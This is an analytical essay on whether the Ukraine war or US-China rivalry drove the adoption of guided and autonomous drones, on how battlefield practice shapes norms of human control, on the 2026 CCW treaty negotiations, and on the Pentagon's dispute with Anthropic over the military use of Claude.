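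Buzzard describes learning as a cycle. A force observes what happens in battle, works out what succeeds and why, and changes its equipment, tactics or organisation. It then tests the changes in experiments, training or combat, and starts again. Buzzard calls "learning velocity" a form of combat power because the side that completes the cycle faster gains the advantage. By this standard, the United States had observed the Shahed by 2022 but completed its first cycle with LUCAS only in 2026, by which time Russia had completed many.

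A force at peace has trouble with the last step because it has no enemy fighting back. Buzzard writes that Ukraine's sense of urgency "cannot be replicated in peacetime". Hoagland (2026), in *I Saw Ukraine's Rapid Adaptation Cycle in Action*, likewise attributes Ukraine's rapid learning to the daily need to survive. Buzzard recommends testing weapons with Ukraine, treating battlefield data as a strategic resource and building permanent links with Ukrainian forces and companies. Western militaries should also use the war to screen the weapons they consider buying.

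This is first-hand evidence, but it comes from someone whose job was to help Ukraine and who saw the war mainly from the Ukrainian side, as the paper acknowledges. It is convincing about how quickly Ukrainian units adapt, but less useful for ranking the United States against China, because neither has tested most of what it learned. Not every fast change is worth copying, particularly for a military that expects to fight somewhere else.

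### What may not transfer to the Pacific

Militaries tend to find lessons that support what they already plan to do. ISW's *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) argues that China's long investment in AI-enabled swarms and large reconnaissance drones is probably distorting what it learns from Ukraine and the Middle East. *Quelles sont les leçons de la guerre en Ukraine* (Bloj, 2026) reports that Chinese military thinkers regard the war in Ukraine as a "transitional phase" before the large-scale use of AI and drone swarms. They could be right, but this view also gives them a reason to disregard evidence that cheap, piloted drones work.

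The Shahed, for example, would have to change. It works well against fixed targets such as refineries, but it is slow. The propeller-driven Geran-2 flies at up to roughly 240 kilometres an hour, so a ship at 20 knots could move nearly 140 kilometres while the drone flew 900. The drone would therefore need a link to an operator, or software to find the ship, even more than a fast missile would. The war has produced a cheap airframe that usually needs little autonomy but might need much more in a Pacific war.

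Distance matters less near Taiwan because Chinese landing ships would have to come within range of small drones. Explosive boats like those Ukraine used against the Russian fleet could also threaten the ships on the way. China sees the value of drones there too. *Autonomous Battlefield* (Cheung and McReynolds, 2025) describes simulated attacks across the Taiwan Strait in which Chinese forces relied heavily on drones, ending with precision airdrops to support a landing.

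Ukraine's methods of production may be the hardest to transfer. Its workshops can replace a cheap Chinese motor with a better one within days, which an American factory could not do during a war with China. A war over Taiwan might also end before anyone had finished a first update to their weapons.

### Two imagined histories

One way to separate the two drivers is to imagine history without one of them, but their separate effects will not add up to their combined effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that guided drones became common in 2025, but would have done so in 2031 without the war, in 2030 without the rivalry and in 2032 without either. Removing the war delays the drones by six years and removing the rivalry delays them by five, but removing both delays them by seven years rather than eleven. Each driver depended partly on the other, so there is no correct way to divide the seven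 years between them.

The table gives the likely delay at each stage of adoption, with the confidence that the evidence allows.

| Stage | Rivalry without the war | War without the rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Uncrewed jets on time (high); cheap guidance a year or two late (moderate) | Uncrewed jets many years late (moderate); cheap guidance on time (high) |
| First fielding | Guided FPV drones and LUCAS late (high), by an uncertain number of years | Little delay in Russia or Ukraine (moderate) |
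| Routine use at scale | The longest delay, perhaps until another large war (high) | Little delay if foreign aid and parts continue, otherwise a long one (low) |
| Doctrine and organisation | Drone branches late (moderate); Chinese swarm doctrine nearly on time (moderate) | Ukraine's drone branch on time (high); American and Chinese changes late (moderate) |

### Removing the war

In this alternative history, Russia does not launch its full-scale invasion in 2022, and the fighting in eastern Ukraine continues at its 2021 level. Computer chips improve, the United States and China compete, and other wars take place as they did in reality.

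Without the war in Ukraine, most of the large prototypes, such as China's GJ-11 and the American uncrewed jets, would still exist, because neither country built them for that war. Cheap terminal guidance might have come a little later, because fewer people would have been looking for a way around jammers. But the cameras, processors and image-recognition software were all commercially available, so someone would probably have combined them within a year or two.

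Without the war in Ukraine, the great powers would have fielded these weapons later. From 2019 to 2022, the Houthis were already using the Shahed design and the rivalry was well under way, yet neither the United States nor China is known to have fielded a copy. Both showed one after Russia began using the drone in large numbers. Another war might also have shown the drone's value, though. Iran fired about 170 drones at Israel in April 2024, only 19 months after the first documented Shahed in Ukraine. The war in Ukraine may therefore have brought LUCAS, the American copy, forward by just a year or two. Guided FPV drones might have been delayed longer, since no other war had so many small drones and jammers.

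Routine use at scale is the stage of adoption that most clearly depended on the war in Ukraine. In 2016, when American planners were already worried about China, Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the army's aviation centre, rejected a larger investment in drones, saying, "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." Ukraine had seven drone companies in 2022 and about 500 by 2026, according to Litnarovych. It is hard to imagine what besides the war would have created so many companies so quickly, or led them to build millions of drones.

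Without the war in Ukraine, doctrine would have changed less evenly. China's plans for swarms predate the invasion, as ISW points out, and would probably have continued. In a counterfactual exercise, War on the Rocks notes that American forces had begun to prepare for war with a major power because of the turn towards Asia and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. But the seizure of Crimea was part of a regional conflict, so this earlier change was not due to great-power rivalry alone. Separate drone branches would probably have come later everywhere, since Ukraine created the first one during the war.

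### Removing the rivalry

A history without great-power rivalry is harder to imagine, because Russia is a great power and rivalry with it is one reason Western governments arm Ukraine. The simplest version removes only the competition between the United States and China, starting in about 2017. In that version, NATO countries still help Ukraine, Chinese companies still sell parts to both sides, and the research of earlier decades has already been done.

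Without great-power rivalry, cheap guidance would still have appeared when it did, because its parts came from civilian markets and jamming gave militaries a reason to develop it. Militaries would have had much less reason to develop uncrewed jets that fly beside fighters. The US Air Force might still have built a few prototypes, but it would have had little reason to plan for 1,000 aircraft.

Without great-power rivalry, Russia would still have put guidance on the Lancet in 2023, and Ukraine would still have wanted an equivalent. Ukraine might have benefited a little, since China would have had less reason to restrict exports of drone parts. But investors would have had less hope of a large Pentagon order after the war, and some American companies might never have gone to Ukraine. It is unclear which of these effects is larger.

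Ukraine would also have created its drone branch in 2024, because it needed one for its war. American and Chinese forces would have had less reason to reorganise. LUCAS might still have appeared nearly as early, though, because its history depends more on regional enemies than on China. The United States sent it to the Middle East and first used it against Iran.

A more drastic version removes all competition among great powers, including Western military aid to Ukraine and Chinese support for Russia. Russia would then have struggled to replace its Iranian antennas and engines so quickly. Ukraine would have been in greater danger. Ryan (2026) reports in *Return to Ukraine* that officials and others in Kyiv told him in November 2026 that Russia had the advantage in long-range strikes and that Ukraine's response depended on its partners. Without those partners, the war might have ended before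 2025, when guided FPV drones became common, or dragged on with fewer weapons. Russia might not even have had a reason to invade. With so many possible outcomes, any estimate of the delay is very uncertain.

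## Whether battlefield practice or great powers set the norms

Norms about how much control a person should keep over a weapon can be habits or agreements. Soldiers and engineers form the habits, and governments negotiate the agreements, usually much later. War can change the habits quickly, as it reportedly did in Gaza when Israeli officers began to spend about 20 seconds checking each target. Great powers have more influence over agreements, because other governments see less point in a weapons treaty that the strongest militaries refuse to join.

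### How a habit becomes a norm

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms* (2022) that norms on the use of force can arise without debate from practice, which includes designing, buying, testing and fighting with weapons. Scholars had paid more attention to norms that began with campaigners and diplomats persuading governments to adopt a rule and then obey it.

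The guns that protect ships from missiles are an example of how this could work. A navy buys a gun that can fire by itself because missiles arrive too fast for people to respond. Crews learn to supervise the gun instead of approving each shot, and training manuals then describe supervision as the crew's proper job. Designers build the next weapon to be supervised in the same way. Decades later, a diplomat can defend the practice because so many navies follow it, although no government ever voted on it.

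Michael Horowitz argues similarly in the interview with Schneider. He points out that nobody supervises a radar-homing missile after launch, even though the radar might be on top of a hospital. He calls such weapons the status quo and says people tend to consider them far better than the area bombing of the Second World War. The comparison is fair, but it also sets the standard for new weapons, so a drone with image recognition has to be only as safe as a missile that militaries already accept.

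Existing weapons affect treaty drafts too. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that India, Japan and Singapore wanted the Geneva definition to cover only weapons that identify targets as well as select and engage them. One of their reasons was that a broader definition might include guided missiles, which armed forces have used for decades.

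### Twenty-four loitering munitions

In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Tom Watts looked for such habits by cataloguing the automated functions of 24 loitering munitions, which at least 16 states had acquired, and studying the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Manufacturers advertise most of the 24 as having a human in the loop who approves the strike, watches through a two-way link and can call off the attack. Bode and Watts nevertheless conclude that sensors and software have already reduced the quality of human control, and may have made it "more nominal than meaningful".

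Their main reason is that operators have more trouble foreseeing where, when and whom a weapon will strike when it can search a wide area for a long time. Bode and Watts also found that forces had come to use loitering munitions against people and in populated areas, and had paid little attention to how far a warhead's effects might spread. In their view, this history has set precedents for how little control is acceptable, and no one has openly examined them.

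The three wars are good evidence that forces now use these weapons against more kinds of target and in more dangerous places. The evidence for weaker control is thinner, because Bode and Watts relied on open sources, which they acknowledge can't show exactly how much control the operators had. The history of the weapons also partly contradicts the claim of weaker control, since an operator has more control over a typical modern loitering munition than over the older Harpy, though perhaps less than over a manually piloted drone.

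The study also dates from May 2023, before terminal guidance became common. Bode and Watts found references to AI in only two of the 24 weapons, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2. Later Russian attacks on Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv fit their warning better than most of the weapons in their catalogue. They published the study with Article 36, a group that campaigns for new rules on weapons. They also call for a binding treaty themselves, but a reader can accept the catalogue without accepting that conclusion.

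### When practice only breaks a rule

Battlefield practice can also erode a norm without replacing it. Kempkey and colleagues list norm erosion among five recurring factors in their account of how smaller wars could lead to catastrophe. A norm erodes when people stop following it, but a new one replaces it only when they also come to regard the new behaviour as acceptable. An army could let drones choose targets for years while its own government kept saying that a person should decide.

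The International Court of Justice drew a similar distinction in *Nicaragua v. United States* in 1986. The court reasoned that a state confirms a rule if it breaks the rule but defends itself by claiming an exception. A new legal custom requires states both to behave differently and to believe that the law permits it. Bode and Huelss write about social standards as well as law, so a habit could shape norms in their sense long before it met the court's test.

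Public statements by governments and companies suggest that the older norm still has some force. Kyiv has not confirmed the report that Ukrainian drones killed without human approval at Chasiv Yar. The IDF denies that its officers reviewed targets so briefly, and the maker of the Kargu-2 stopped calling it autonomous after the bad publicity about Libya. They would have less reason to be careful if they expected everyone to approve. But none of them gave up the weapon or the software, and they may become less careful once more militaries have them.

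Wartime violations have sometimes led governments to reinforce a rule and sometimes weakened it. Armies used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War despite an 1899 declaration against it. Governments banned its use again in 1925, and Germany, Britain and the United States did not use it against each other in battle in the Second World War. In the 1930s governments also agreed that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety. Germany, Britain and the United States all broke this rule in the Second World War. The judges at Nuremberg did not count Germany's violations when they sentenced the German admiral Karl Dönitz, partly because the Allies had done the same.

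Usefulness may explain much of the difference, since sinking ships without warning worked very well and gas had rarely been decisive. If so, autonomous drones are more like submarines than gas. An army that finds they can hit the right targets despite jamming is unlikely to give them up, whatever its diplomats say.

### Ukraine's rule and the pressure on it

UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy on the deployment of AI-driven autonomous weapons. The prohibition may therefore be less firm than it sounds, because a ministry can usually change its own rules more easily than a government can abandon a published policy.

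Jamming makes the rule hard to follow literally, because a pilot who has lost the link can't verify anything in the final seconds. If the drone then picks a target from a library of permitted ones, the ministry could say that someone had approved that class of target before launch. The human decision would then be made during planning instead of at the end of the flight, without any change to the rule's wording.

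Ukraine might reasonably allow full autonomy in interceptor drones first, as navies did with guns that shoot down missiles. Interceptors attack other drones, so a mistake is less likely to kill someone, and a large raid may include more targets than the available pilots can handle. UNITED24 Media credits interceptors with nearly 30 per cent of Ukraine's aerial kills, and with success rates as high as 95 per cent when AI assists them. If Ukraine allowed full autonomy, crews would get used to weapons that need no approval, and developers could adapt some of the software for drones that attack vehicles. Bode and Huelss describe this kind of gradual change.

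Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument". In his example, an operator who overrules the software and is right gains nothing, so operators will tend to defer to the machine. The example does not cover what happens when the operator defers and the machine is wrong. Ukrainian crews fight mostly on their own territory, where the wrong target may be a Ukrainian soldier or civilian, so they have a strong reason to check the target when they have time.

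Some people dismiss the whole debate, arguing that a country fighting for survival should not have to justify its weapons before using them. Their best argument is that Russia keeps attacking while Ukraine explains itself, and the foreigners who want an explanation are not the ones harmed by the delay. Hoskins, who is sceptical about human control, expects countries to act out of necessity anyway: "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible."

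But the laws of war apply to a defender as much as to an aggressor. Ukraine is a party to the 1977 first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be lawful. A government can conduct this review quickly and in secret, so it need not cause the delay that Ukraine's defenders worry about. The argument from survival would also excuse too many governments, since Russia and Israel have both described their wars as existential.

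Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told UNITED24 Media that the rules clearly needed to be clarified. Clearer rules could help Ukrainian developers know what they are allowed to build. But Ukraine has some reason to be wary of rules written mainly by countries at peace, which would lose much less than Ukraine if a treaty prohibited a useful weapon.

### What the Geneva conference decided

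The CCW's expert group agreed in September 2026 on elements for a possible instrument, but not on whether to make them law. A week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and deleted important paragraphs, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Austria also said another mandate merely to discuss the subject would settle nothing.

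Two proposals to start negotiations followed in October. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed 30 days over two years, with a draft by 2028. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

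Several other counts of support differ in what they measure. Bruun and colleagues list 42 states that said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, gives a figure of 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news site, describes the 98 more cautiously as states "supporting or open to negotiating" a binding instrument.

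| Date | Number of states | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiating in the CCW on the basis of the expert group's draft |
| September 2026 | Over 70 | The expert group's draft as a basis for negotiations |
| October 2026 | 163 | Negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be binding |
| November 2026 | 98 | A binding instrument, or openness to one |

If all 98 were CCW members, they would make up 77 per cent of the 128, easily enough to win in a body that decides by majority.

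Before the conference began on 16 November, diplomats expected Russia to start by objecting to the practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). On the first day Russia did block the agenda. The supporters of a treaty then gave way step by step (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Their "protocol" became an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the group was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions under the draft text. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, the verb was "elaborate" and the text no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

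The expert group therefore has a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus. Governments will decide only at the end whether it should be a binding protocol. The Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* said that a protocol "at least … remains a possibility".

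The change of verb probably matters less than the consensus rule. A group that "elaborates" a text can still write strict rules into it, but in 2028 any member can block them from becoming binding. Meanwhile, militaries will have two more years to get used to weapons that a treaty might restrict. In Ukraine, guided drones became routine within the last two years.

### Who opposed binding rules

At the September meeting, Russia said that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions. It also said that autonomous weapons had "big advantages" and could reduce harm in war. Russia does want human control, but it wants each state to decide what form this should take. It called the CCW, where it can veto any decision, the best forum for the subject and said that discussing it elsewhere would be counterproductive.

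China said much less, and its position was harder to interpret. It supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept. This leaves room for a treaty without committing China to one. In 2025 China had joined Israel, Russia and the United States in insisting that the talks cover only "lethal" weapons, although most states wanted a broader scope.

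The United States favoured voluntary norms at the November conference, according to Jurist. In 2025 it had argued that human judgement and control are useful for complying with the law but are not themselves legal requirements. Israel had doubts about the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which most states endorsed, because it was unclear whether this would apply during design and deployment as well as use. Both countries voted against the UN resolution in October.

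Ukraine's position is the least clear. It did not join the 42 states that were ready to negotiate in 2025, but it was not among the five that voted no a year later. In February 2026 it signed a non-binding declaration on the responsible military use of AI, according to UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use*. South Korea signed it too. Ukraine therefore seems willing to accept principles, at least when they don't limit what it can deploy.

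| State | Great power? | Fighting in 2026? | Vote on 29 October 2026 | Position on new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Yes | Yes | Against | Existing law is enough |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Against | Voluntary norms |
| China | Yes | No | Not against | Rules by consensus, legal form left open |
| Israel | No | Yes | Against | Opposed to binding rules |
| Ukraine | No | Yes | Not against | Signed non-binding principles |

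The other two votes against came from Belarus and North Korea, both close partners of Russia. Two of the three great powers therefore voted no, compared with only three of the other 174 or so states that took part, or less than 2 per cent. Great-power status looks like a strong predictor of a no vote, although three countries are a very small sample.

War on its own is a poor predictor of whether a state opposed the resolution. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024. Some governments were fighting several of these at once, but far more than five states must still have been at war, and most of them did not oppose the resolution. Colombia, Nigeria and Mozambique were all fighting armed groups when they joined the 42. Palestine also joined, as did Pakistan, which had fought India that May and told the November conference that the convention's credibility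 depended on its decision. A state that fears autonomous weapons more than it expects to benefit from them has good reason to want a treaty, even during a war.

The timing suggests that the combination of great-power status and war doesn't explain the US vote, even though the two great powers that voted no were also the two that fought wars in 2026. The United States had endorsed non-binding plans for military AI at summits in 2023 and 2024, then refused the February 2026 declaration before its air campaign against Iran began. It was a great power throughout, so its status can't explain the change. A new administration in Washington is a more likely explanation.

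Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* attributes the American refusal to a fear that international rules would slow the US military's use of AI and erode its lead, and to reluctance to write rules with China. These motives are an analyst's interpretation rather than an American statement. They fit the view that states oppose binding rules when they think they are ahead, which could also explain Israel's vote. But that view can't be the whole explanation, because France and Germany have large arms industries and were among the 42.

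The majority could write a treaty without the great powers. Bruun and colleagues mention the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, which governments negotiated outside the UN. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. A regional war has since weakened the mine ban. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine because they wanted the option of mining their borders. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise lose members that came to feel threatened.

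### Limits written into a contract

In early 2026 the Pentagon also faced limits on autonomous weapons from a supplier, Anthropic. The two disputed the use of Claude for such weapons and for mass surveillance. The dispute involved norms inside a great power, but it was about a private company's terms of sale.

The Pentagon and Anthropic may have disagreed less about weapons than their quarrel suggested. Horowitz told Schneider that, as far as he knew, the Pentagon was not trying to build weapons that run on language models. Anthropic was worried about a request that might come later. It did not object to autonomous weapons in principle, but thought its own models were not yet reliable enough for them. Horowitz agreed that the models were not ready, and doubted that a weapon using them would pass the Pentagon's own review. Schneider suspected that surveillance was the harder issue.

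Horowitz also said that American rules on the use of force, backed by the laws of war, do more to keep people involved in decisions than Directive 3000.09, which mainly governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. Schneider asked what good those rules would do if a defence secretary told commanders to kill everyone on a boat. Horowitz replied that the problem would then be the Pentagon breaking the law, not AI. That is a fair distinction, but it means the rules offer little reassurance to a company that doubts the Pentagon will obey the law.

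A supplier can enforce some limits through technology as well as by contract. Claude runs in data centres, and a drone that has lost its link can't reach a data centre. Horowitz therefore thinks that a company that supplied AI only through the cloud could be fairly confident that its AI would not end up controlling an autonomous weapon. The same restriction would not keep the AI out of decision-support systems such as Maven, which worry Horowitz more.

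Contracts are a weak basis for a norm because they bind only the parties and last only until the next negotiation. The Pentagon can look for a supplier with fewer conditions, even if switching takes time. Contracts also face a democratic objection. As Schneider summarised the government's view, voters elected the administration, so a company should not overrule it.

A company also loses most of its influence once a customer can run the product without it, as Russia does with the Nvidia computers in its drones.
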